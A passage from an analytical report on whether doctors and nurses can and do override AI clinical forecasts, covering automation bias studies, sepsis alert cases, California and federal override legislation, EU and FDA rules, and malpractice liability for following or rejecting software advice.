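In most of the research above, people and models made their forecasts separately. A doctor who reads the software's output before deciding might do better than either alone, or might lose the benefit of one of them.

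Much of the recent work concerns large language models. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial published in 2026, doctors saw real patients with or without help from a chatbot called PreA. To check whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, the researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish the two groups' notes. It did little better than chance. The notes also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment plans.

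The researchers take this as strong evidence that doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's conclusions wholesale. That is reassuring, but the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot. The comparison also can't show how doctors would have responded to a wrong answer, which matters most when the recommendation is to withdraw treatment.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, another 2026 study, tested a system that made spoken suggestions while physicians questioned simulated patients. The researchers report a sign of overreliance, and they argue that the value of such software may depend as much on how it fits into a doctor's reasoning as on how capable it is.

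An earlier trial shows that physicians can have good advice available and not benefit from it. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, researchers in 2024 gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use the usual resources, and half could also consult a language model. Their answers earned points for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps.

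| | Diagnostic reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% |
| Physicians with the language model as well | 76% |
| Language model alone | about 90% |

The two-point gap between the groups of physicians was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians who had the model would apparently have scored far better if they had submitted its answers.

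Some of the doctors may have seen good answers and rejected them. But others may never have seen them, because a doctor who asks a chatbot one narrow question will get less out of it than a researcher who gives it the whole case. A hospital system that printed a forecast for every patient would at least remove that difficulty. Later results are somewhat better. The copilot study cites a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting larger gains when doctors are trained to use AI or when the software is part of a collaborative way of working. Language models have also become much more capable since GPT-4, so a doctor who rejects good advice now gives up more, but this doesn't show that doctors will reject less of it.

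### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led one to correct it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in clinical decision support. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the bias's size.

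In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written it. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was right, about 80% of the radiologists' own ratings were right. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for the most experienced.

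The same figures contain the opposite error. A radiologist who gives a wrong rating beside a correct suggestion must have rejected good advice, and all three groups did so nearly a fifth of the time or slightly more. If those rates held across the last 40 images, the override arithmetic works out roughly as follows:

| Readers | Right suggestions spoiled (of 28) | Wrong suggestions corrected (of 12) | Images rated correctly |
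|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 5.7 | 2.4 | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.2 | 3.0 | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5.0 | 5.5 | 71% |
| Anyone who copied every suggestion | 0 | 0 | 70% |

The most experienced radiologists scored about as well as they would have by copying the AI, which was wrong 30% of the time. The others would have scored higher by copying it. Experience hardly changed how often radiologists rejected good advice, but it more than doubled how often they corrected bad advice. If the same is true in intensive care, a hospital that relies on overrides to catch errors should have a senior doctor review the recommendation.

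*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, who were also significantly less accurate at diagnosis with wrong AI recommendations than with none. Correct recommendations reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That is possible only if participants were right less than 10% of the time on their own, so the figure is presumably an odds ratio. A tenfold rise in the odds would raise accuracy from 50% to about 91%.

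The balance between those effects depends on how often the software is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors are right 70% of the time on their own, 90% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. Software that is right in 85% of cases raises their accuracy to 82.5%, though they would reach 85% by always following it. If the software is right in only 60% of cases, their accuracy is 70%, the same as without it. They would do better without any software less accurate than that.

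### What might reduce either error

An explanation of why the software recommends withdrawal lets a doctor look for a flaw in the reasoning, but it doesn't reliably help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that visual or written explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. One possible reason is that people take the existence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content.

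Language models could make this worse, because they write fluent and assured explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this concern plausible, but none of the studies it found had tested it directly. The form of the explanation may also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that most research on doctors and language models has scored the diagnoses and neglected the explanations, so it compares several explanation formats in radiology. For the woman on day 4, the list of inputs recommended earlier would probably be more useful than a paragraph.

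Showing how certain a forecast is should help a doctor decide when to trust it. The probability partly shows this, since a forecast of 1% leaves much less room for an override than one of 8%. The screen could also show how much data the forecast is based on. If two of 25 similar patients recovered, the forecast is 8%, but the true chance could plausibly be from 2% to 25%. If 200 of 2,500 recovered, the forecast is still 8%, but the plausible range is about 7% to 9%. A doctor has good reason to rely more on her own examination when the forecast comes from the smaller sample.

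A narrow range can also mislead, because it doesn't account for patients who would have recovered if treatment had not been withdrawn. The screen should therefore show the number of withdrawals next to the range.

Recording one's own judgement before seeing the forecast, as Kempt and Nagel suggested for diagnosis, also keeps the two estimates separate, which a hospital needs if it is to combine them. Combining them can help, since the severity score could improve the staff's estimates in Boeck and colleagues' study. A doctor who reads a forecast of 8% and then writes down 10% may have added nothing. If she had written 30% first, the gap would have prompted her to look for the reason.

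She may then defend her 30%, because people dislike abandoning a view they have put in writing. A measure against automation bias could therefore lead doctors to reject more good forecasts without good reason. The hospital could limit this by asking her to write a second estimate after seeing the forecast and to state the fact that explains any remaining difference. Over time, it could use the pairs of estimates to check whether doctors move towards the forecast when it is right, and whether they also do so when it is wrong.

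### From written cases to a ventilator

These experiments mostly concern diagnosis, and many use written cases or simulated patients. A mammogram has a correct rating that researchers can look up, so they can count good and bad overrides exactly. Researchers also usually count a missed diagnosis and a false alarm as one error each, which is the wrong measure for overrides of a recommendation to withdraw treatment.

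Automation bias could be stronger in decisions about life support. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. A radiologist can look at the image again, but the doctor can't verify on day 4 a forecast about the woman's life months from now. But intensive care teams usually have days to decide, several doctors see the patient, and most people hesitate longer before ending a life than before rating an image, all of which could weaken the bias. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

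Doctors who might use such forecasts seem drawn both to trusting them too much and to dismissing them too readily. In *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, Postill, Dent and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Canadian trainees about a hypothetical tool that would predict how many weeks a seriously ill patient had left. Some welcomed the certainty of a "deadline" that doctors, patient and family could all accept. Others would treat the prediction with caution, and one professed a belief in miracles. Many understood little about how such a tool would work and assumed that all AI resembled ChatGPT. Such interviews can reveal attitudes but not what a doctor would do with a recommendation about a real patient.

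Researchers have come closer to measuring real overrides in decisions about when patients can leave intensive care. *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* compared physicians' judgements with a model developed on 17,852 admissions. The physicians agreed with the model on 84.5% of patients. The researchers then examined how often patients came to harm within 72 hours when doctors had discharged them although the model classified them as unready. The design is sensible, and it works because the outcome is visible soon after the doctor disagrees with the model. Patients who leave too early can also be readmitted.

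Part of that method would work for life support. When a doctor overrides a recommendation to withdraw treatment, treatment continues, and the hospital can see whether the patient recovers. The hospital could then measure how often these overrides are right and compare that rate with the one in ten that the arithmetic requires. It could not check the recommendations that doctors follow, because nobody finds out whether those patients would have recovered.

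Such a record would take years to build. Suppose doctors override 60 such recommendations in that time and nine of the patients recover. That is 15%, well above 10%, but with so few patients the true rate could be from about 8% to 26%. Some of the other 51 will have died after a later decision to withdraw treatment, so the hospital would have to report those deaths separately instead of counting them all as mistaken overrides. The record would also omit any patient whose doctor thought the software was wrong but followed it anyway.

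## Whether clinicians are free to override

A doctor may follow a recommendation she believes is wrong because overriding it would be too difficult or too risky for her. Hospital policy can allow her to override it without providing what she needs to do so. On day 4, an intensivist who doubts the 8% forecast needs time to examine the woman again, a list of the software's inputs to check for mistakes, and enough nurses to keep caring for a ventilated patient. She also needs to be able to act without waiting for permission, and to trust that the hospital won't punish her if the woman dies anyway.

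Fear of punishment can change even a careful doctor's decision. Suppose a patient values recovery at 19 times the harm of a failed attempt, so she would want treatment continued if her chance of recovery were above 5%. Her doctor expects trouble after overriding a recommendation to withdraw if the patient doesn't recover, and minds that trouble as much as the harm to the patient. A failed attempt therefore counts twice as much for the doctor, whose threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 19), or about 9.5%. If the forecast gives an 8% chance of recovery, the patient's values favour continuing, but the doctor has a reason to stop.

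A doctor has much less to fear from wrongly following a forecast that recommends withdrawing treatment than from wrongly overriding it. If she withdraws treatment from someone who would have recovered, nobody finds out, but the whole unit knows if she overrides the software and the patient dies after three more weeks on a ventilator. A hospital that disciplines only the mistakes it can see will therefore push its doctors towards withdrawal, even if nobody intends this.

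### Nurses and sepsis alerts

Much of the first-hand testimony about overriding comes from nurses and concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs quick treatment. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman came to the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and warned that her kidneys couldn't cope, so the fluid might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

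The woman may well have had sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert, so a more accurate forecast wouldn't have helped him. His evidence was as good as the broken leg in Meehl's example, since anyone who looked could see the catheter. But his override succeeded only because a doctor happened to be within earshot. The hospital wouldn't comment on the case, but told the magazine that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. That can be true of the software, which had no power to order anything, even though the protocol and the charge nurse left Hart very little freedom to refuse the treatment.

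*Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes an alert that flagged sepsis in a patient of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong because it didn't allow for the patient's leukaemia. But the hospital's rules required nurses to follow the protocol for flagged patients, and she needed a doctor's approval to override it.

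Requiring a nurse to ask a doctor before overriding the forecast can be sensible, since it provides a second opinion. Its effect depends on what happens to the patient in the meantime. For sepsis, where delay can kill, there is a case for starting treatment while the nurse looks for a doctor. For withdrawal of life support, treatment should continue by default until everyone whose approval the hospital requires has given it, so a hospital should not apply its sepsis rule to end-of-life care.

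Checking alerts also takes time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimated for Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, yet hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. He said in National Nurse (2024), his union's magazine, that following up a false alert could take nearly an hour, including a call to the attending physician and a written report.

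Under the threshold formula, an alert that is right half the time about something lethal is well worth checking. But the hour a check takes comes out of the care of other patients who are also very sick. A nurse who can't spare the hour may sign off an alert after a glance, and the hospital's records will still show a completed check. Kaiser told Scientific American that decisions remain with its care teams and that it rigorously tests the tools.

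Beebe is a union representative, and the union was campaigning for new AI laws, so these accounts come from one side of a labour dispute. But her hospital's actions lend some support to one of her complaints. It tried a chest sensor called BioButton on her unit, where she found its alerts vague and felt that managers saw questions about it as resistance to technology. After about a year the hospital dropped the device, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. The pilot was a better way to settle whether the alerts were useful than individual overrides would have been, because it compared them with what nurses were already noticing.

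In a 2024 survey by a nurses' union, 40% of nurses at facilities with automated predictions of patients' outcomes, complications or discharge needs said they couldn't modify the scores to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024). A union's survey may overrepresent nurses with complaints. It also isn't obvious that nurses should be able to change a score. If a nurse changed the woman's 8% to 15%, the hospital would lose the original figure and couldn't check which was closer. The nurse needs a way to record her disagreement next to the forecast and to act on it, but the survey question didn't measure whether nurses had one.

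Wells and Park (2026) take a broader view in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose night shift combines the experiences of real nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI tool, and before the shift she spends a week failing to find anyone who can override the scheduling software. Wells and Park built their inventory of tools from focus groups with nurses and a review of industry and news sources, then refined it at a workshop. This is a reasonable way to identify problems, but it can't show how common they are.

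Wells and Park also start from a position, arguing that researchers should ask how a tool shifts power at work, not only whether it meets technical benchmarks. Some of their evidence overlaps with the accounts above. They cite a union survey and the Scientific American article for the claim that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. A reader who saw all three might mistake them for independent confirmation.

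Still, Susan's trouble with the schedule could affect the woman on day 4. A nurse has to be at the bedside long enough to see the woman turn, or seem to turn, towards her daughter's voice. If scheduling software has left the unit short of nurses that night, the staff may miss it, and the doctor would then have no basis for an override.

### A target tied to the forecast

An employer can discourage staff from overriding a forecast without forbidding it. The insurer UnitedHealth, through its subsidiary naviHealth, used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how many days of nursing-home or rehabilitation care older people in private Medicare plans would need after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth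 denied that the tool makes coverage decisions and described it as a guide.

If a target like that applied to each patient, a forecast of 20 days would leave less than five hours of leeway. If it applied to an employee's average, she could give one patient three extra days only by taking three from others. Either way, she could have full formal authority to disagree with the software but little room to use that authority.

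Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota the same month. They alleged that the company used nH Predict to cut off care that doctors considered necessary, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Even if that figure is right, it isn't the error rate for all denials, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead, without ruling on whether the allegations were true.

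An insurer can restore payment after a successful appeal, though a frail patient may not be able to make up for the weeks of rehabilitation she missed. An intensive care unit could put the same pressure on doctors making irreversible decisions simply by comparing how long each doctor's patients stay on average with the software's forecasts and raising the difference at the doctor's annual review.

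### The law California passed

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven of nine union-sponsored AI bills but vetoed the other two, which would have protected healthcare workers (Johnson 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Two of the nine dealt directly with clinicians who disagree with software. He signed one, AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and vetoed the other, AB 2575.

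AB 1979 covers any AI system whose predictions or recommendations aid decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment, so it would presumably cover the software in the woman's case. Its main duty became weaker as the bill went through the legislature:

| Version | What a hospital would have to do |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Not use AI to replace a licensed professional's judgement |
| April | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the software's output, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when approving a decision based on it |
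| July, and as enacted | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional keeps the ability to exercise independent judgement |

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed dropping AB 1979's ban on "replacing" judgement and instead banning decisions based solely on software. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) gives the April wording, and a later analysis by the board shows that a softer duty had replaced it by July. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires a hospital to "take reasonable steps to ensure" that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment".

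Law firms have summarised the legal duty differently. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes a duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that a provider "exercises independent clinical judgment". Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) correctly describes a duty to preserve the provider's ability to exercise that judgment.

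In a hypothetical case, a doctor approves 40 recommendations in a shift without opening a chart. The hospital would have broken the law under the April wording, because she exercised no judgement. The enacted wording lets it argue that she was free to exercise it.

Hospitals had a serious objection to the stricter version. In *Vote NO on AB 1979*, Farouk (2026) argued on behalf of the California Hospital Association that a duty to "ensure" independent judgement was unenforceable, because it would make the hospital responsible for something only the individual clinician can do. The association became neutral after the changes, according to its *Bill Tracker*.

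Farouk is right that a hospital can't control what goes on in a doctor's head. But it controls how many patients she has, what the screen shows her and what happens to her after an override. A law could set standards for these without requiring the hospital to guarantee what she thinks. Regulators and courts might come to interpret "reasonable steps" this way, since a hospital that allowed two minutes for each decision could hardly claim to have taken them.

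AB 1979 places the duty on institutions, but the enforcement it spells out is mostly against individuals. State medical boards handle violations by physicians, and licensing boards can seek an injunction where a violation amounts to practising without a licence. Other remedies remain available, but the bill sets no specific penalty for a hospital that leaves its doctors too little time to disagree.

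AB 1979 forbids hospitals from using AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. This would rule out software that stopped a ventilator by itself. It arguably also covers a doctor who signs off on 40 cases without reading the charts, because the software did all the work. But the text doesn't specify how much a person has to do before the software is no longer acting independently.

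Holland & Knight describes two other bills Newsom signed that might give clinicians some of the information and protection they need to override a forecast. SB 503 requires developers to document a system's training data, performance and foreseeable risks, though they have to give this only to the hospital, not to the doctor. From July 2027, SB 947 bars employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based on software output alone. A hospital whose software scored nurses on how often they followed alerts would need other evidence before acting on a bad score.

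### The protection Newsom vetoed

AB 2575 would have forbidden employer retaliation "based solely on" a direct patient care worker's override of, or reliance on, a decision support system. A worker could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could have investigated and fined the employer. The bill would also have limited one legal defence for those who develop or deploy such software.

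The argument for protecting workers who follow a recommendation, as well as those who override it, is that either choice can get them into trouble. The bill's author, Assembly Member Liz Ortega, argued in a rationale quoted by the Medical Board of California that employers press healthcare workers to defer to systems that may be opaque or wrong, and that the workers also risk blame when they follow a bad recommendation. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* calls nurses "the last line of defense" for patients. Hart's case supports the union's argument better than that phrase does, because the right to use his judgement would have been worth little if his employer could have dismissed him for refusing to give the fluids.

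The hospitals' best argument is that overrides can also harm patients. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) warned senators that a hospital could become liable for correcting a clinician's error through peer review or discipline, which would leave it no way to deal with someone who kept ignoring good advice. The worry has some basis, since radiologists in the mammogram experiment rejected about a fifth of correct suggestions.

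There is also some clinical evidence for sepsis. The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* describes a study of the TREWS system. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than when clinicians dismissed the alert, confirmed it later or never dealt with it. The researchers adjusted for how the patients presented and how ill they were. Clinicians who respond quickly to alerts may be quick to prescribe antibiotics anyway, but a hospital would be negligent if it ignored who was dismissing alerts.

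The hospital association also claimed that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review or supervision. This doesn't fit the version the legislature passed two weeks later, which GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow their employer's written policies, except for any policy that required them to defer to the software. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for a careless override. The final version didn't include the disclosure duties the association had attacked.

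According to Holland & Knight, Newsom gave two main reasons for the veto. He considered the "solely based on" test impractical, and he thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, also emphasises the point about expertise and adds that Newsom's message didn't discuss the limit on legal defences.

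The legislature tried to deal with the problem of expertise in the final text by not requiring the Labor Commissioner to make a final finding on whether a worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital dismissed Hart and cited unsafe practice, the Commissioner could not decide whether that was the real reason without some idea of whether withholding the fluids was unsafe, which is a medical question. Newsom's objection therefore has some force, though the Commissioner could have asked a licensing board or an independent doctor for advice.

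His objection to "solely" also has force, but the word should worry nurses more than hospitals. A manager who wanted to punish an override could also cite late paperwork, and the override would no longer be the only reason. The word was probably added to reassure critics. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) records a committee's concern that the retaliation ban might shield employees from professional accountability and place it all on the employer, and notes that amendments followed. A test of whether the hospital would have taken the same action without the override would protect workers better and still let hospitals discipline bad practice.

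### The federal bill

The *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), a U.S. Senate bill, would go further than AB 2575. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee, a stage at which a bill has no legal force.

The proposal would require employers to have a policy that lets professionals override an output "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient. Employers would also have to train staff in the software's limitations and in how to override it. Each employer would need a committee on the technology that meets at least every three months and has at least as many non-managers as managers.

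The bill would bar employers from taking adverse action "because" someone overrode the software in line with the policy, which avoids the problem with "solely". Adverse action includes dismissal, a worse schedule, a poor performance review and the loss of admitting privileges. Fines would run up to $76,987 for a violation and $769,870 for a repeat. The bill also covers health plans and the professionals who make their coverage decisions, so it could apply to targets of the kind reported at naviHealth.

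But it would leave enforcement of the ban on adverse action to the Department of Labor, which raises the same objection about medical expertise. Unlike AB 2575, it doesn't expressly protect a professional who followed the software and turned out to be wrong. It also doesn't mention staffing, so a hospital could comply with every provision and still have too few nurses for anyone to question an alert.

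The bill's rule on data is harder to assess. Employers would have to prohibit sharing data on how often a particular professional overrides the software, except to inform patients or for legal proceedings. This would make it difficult for managers to use the figures against that professional. It might also stop a hospital from learning whose overrides are usually right, even though the cardiac arrest study found that clinicians differ widely in accuracy. The bill lets hospitals review the software's performance, and they could probably still collect the reasons for overrides without names. That is enough to improve the model but not to help a doctor whose overrides are repeatedly wrong.

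### European rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

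In Europe, software that recommends treatment usually counts as a medical device. If a device relies on AI and needs an outside body's approval, the AI Act classes it as high-risk. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028.

On paper, this standard comes closer to real review than California's law does, because it includes training and support as well as permission to override. An intensivist who could override the 8% forecast but had never learned what data it came from wouldn't meet it. But Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. It ensures that somebody can intervene, but it doesn't require that person to examine each recommendation or spend a minimum time on it. Hospitals and regulators will have to decide how much support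 is enough.

The AI Act has a stricter rule for one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equivalent rule for software that recommends withdrawing life support, so a hospital that wants a second doctor to check such a recommendation has to make that rule itself.

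Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but they are narrower for health data. Under European regulators' guidelines, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data, so the doctor who signed 40 recommendations unread would not meet the standard.

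In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 when it produces a score, if the bank deciding whether to lend "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculated the probability that people would repay loans. The court rejected an argument organisations had relied on, that the software only produced a score and a person made the decision.

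A forecast of an 8% chance of independent life is also a score, and a hospital might draw on it just as strongly. If its doctors withdrew life support in nearly every case where the software recommended it, a family could argue that the software had in effect made the decision. That argument may not succeed, because the court was concerned with a gap in protection that arises when one company produces the score and another acts on it. It might rule differently if a hospital ran its own model and examined every patient.

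Even a successful claim could come too late. Where an exception permits an automated decision, Article 22 usually entitles the person to ask for human intervention and to contest the result. The woman on day 4 can do neither, so her daughter would have to act for her, and could do so only if she knew that the hospital had used a forecast. A hospital that took these rights seriously would tell the family about the forecast before meeting them to discuss withdrawing treatment, and would offer a fresh review by a doctor while treatment continued.

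### American device rules

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software for professionals isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information about the patient or other medical knowledge, and it must support a professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

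In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on how it applies these conditions. It relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but the independent review condition still applies because it is in the statute. Software that read the woman's EEG or brain scan directly would be a device even if her doctor could follow its reasoning.

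This gives developers a reason to disclose their software's inputs and logic, which is some of the information a doctor needs to override a forecast. It doesn't require hospitals to make sure doctors use that information. The developer has to make independent review possible, but the software keeps its exemption even if every doctor accepts its recommendations without reading the explanation. FDA approval of a device also doesn't guarantee that a doctor will have time to question its recommendations.

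### Telling a review from a signature

A hospital could look for signs that its doctors aren't properly reviewing recommendations. Suppose that 5% of the software's recommendations are wrong and that a careful reviewer would catch half of these errors. She would then override about one recommendation in 40. The probability that careful reviewers would approve 200 recommendations in a row would be 0.975 to the power of 200, or about 0.6%, so a hospital that saw such a run would have good reason to think that nobody was checking.

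After 40 recommendations, the probability of seeing no overrides would be about 36%, so the hospital could learn almost nothing from seeing none. Recommendations to withdraw life support are rare enough that one intensive care unit might need years to reach 200. The hospital could get an answer sooner by testing doctors on simulated patients, some with an error planted in their records, such as a high sedative level that the software has recorded as cleared. If doctors approve withdrawal for the patients with planted errors, the hospital should find out whether they lacked the time to check the blood test, couldn't see it on the screen or didn't feel free to object.

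## Who is liable when the decision was wrong

Suppose the woman's doctor misses a real error of that kind by overlooking a blood test that shows the sedative hasn't cleared. The team withdraws life support on day 4 and the woman dies. Her daughter may blame the doctor, a licensing board may discipline the doctor, and a court may order somebody to pay compensation, but each of these depends on different facts.

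A doctor who takes a serious risk with a woman's life, when there was time for a minute's checking that would have avoided it, is morally at fault whether or not she would have woken. Licensing boards judge how a doctor practised, so they don't necessarily need proof of harm either. Holland & Knight notes that violations of AB 1979 will count as unprofessional conduct in California.

To win a malpractice case in the United States or Germany, however, the patient's side must show that the doctor owed a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). If the family cannot show that the breach caused the injury, this doctor could deserve blame and lose her licence but owe them nothing. Under product liability law, by contrast, a developer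 may have to pay for a defective product even if nobody was careless.

### Following or rejecting the recommendation

The usual starting point is *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen. They imagined software that recommends a dose of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, and varied whether the dose is standard care, whether the advice is correct, and whether the doctor follows it. The patient is harmed in four of the eight combinations, but Price and his colleagues expected the doctor to be liable in only two of these, where she had departed from standard care. On this view, a doctor who harms her patient by rejecting correct but unorthodox advice is not liable, so the legally safest way for her to use the software is to confirm the treatment she already planned.

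The woman on day 4 is a simpler case because the software has made only one recommendation, to withdraw.

| | She would not have recovered | She would have recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows it and withdraws | She dies, as she would have or after a longer time unconscious. There is little to sue over. | She dies. The doctor may be liable if withdrawal departed from standard care and the family can prove what the woman lost. |
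| The doctor rejects it and continues | She has weeks of treatment that she may not have wanted. A claim is possible but difficult. | She recovers, and there is no injury. |

The columns describe how things would have turned out, but a court judges the doctor by what a competent doctor would have done with the information available on day 4. If the 8% is accurate, eight in every hundred such patients would recover, so one lost recovery doesn't show that anybody was careless.

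If the team had cooled the woman, a doctor who withdrew treatment on day 4 because of the forecast would be acting sooner than the American Heart Association's guidelines advise, and under Price and his colleagues' scheme the software's advice wouldn't protect the doctor from liability. If the team hadn't cooled her, and she had several of the recognised signs of a poor outcome, withdrawing treatment with her family's agreement would probably count as standard care even if it was a mistake.

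Continuing treatment for a few more days is nearly always within standard care, unless the patient had refused it. Even then, courts have been slow to treat being kept alive as an injury. In 2019 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused damages to a man whose father had spent years on a feeding tube with advanced dementia, because it would not regard human life as a harm. Traditional malpractice law therefore gives the doctor on day 4 a mild reason to wait, partly offsetting the pressure to withdraw treatment described in the previous section.

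### A standard that no longer rests on custom

Price and his colleagues assume in their scheme that courts measure doctors against what other doctors usually do. That was already changing in some American states. In 2024 the American Law Institute approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law, which gives less weight to customary practice and more to competent care. Judges often follow the Institute's summaries of the law. Tacconelli and colleagues describe the same shift in Germany, where the standard is moving towards what a competent doctor would do with the knowledge and resources available.

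Software the hospital has bought is one of those resources. De Lazzaro and colleagues write that in Italy a doctor may be negligent if she relies on a system uncritically or refuses without justification to use a validated one. Custom may no longer protect a doctor who rejects good but unorthodox advice. But the requirement that the system be validated should help her if she rejects an 8% forecast, because past withdrawals make such a forecast hard to validate.

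### What mock jurors thought

American juries decide many of the malpractice cases that reach trial, and their likely verdicts influence settlements in other cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, used Price and his colleagues' cancer case to test potential jurors' views. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356, having excluded the rest mainly for failing comprehension questions. Each participant read one of four versions of the case, in which software recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

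Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans, and in 2023–2024 with 248 doctors from four German university hospitals. German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the doctors represented the people whose opinion would probably decide a case there. Higher scores mean less blame.

| | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
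|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose advised, doctor follows | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose advised, doctor rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose advised, doctor follows | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose advised, doctor rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a slip.)

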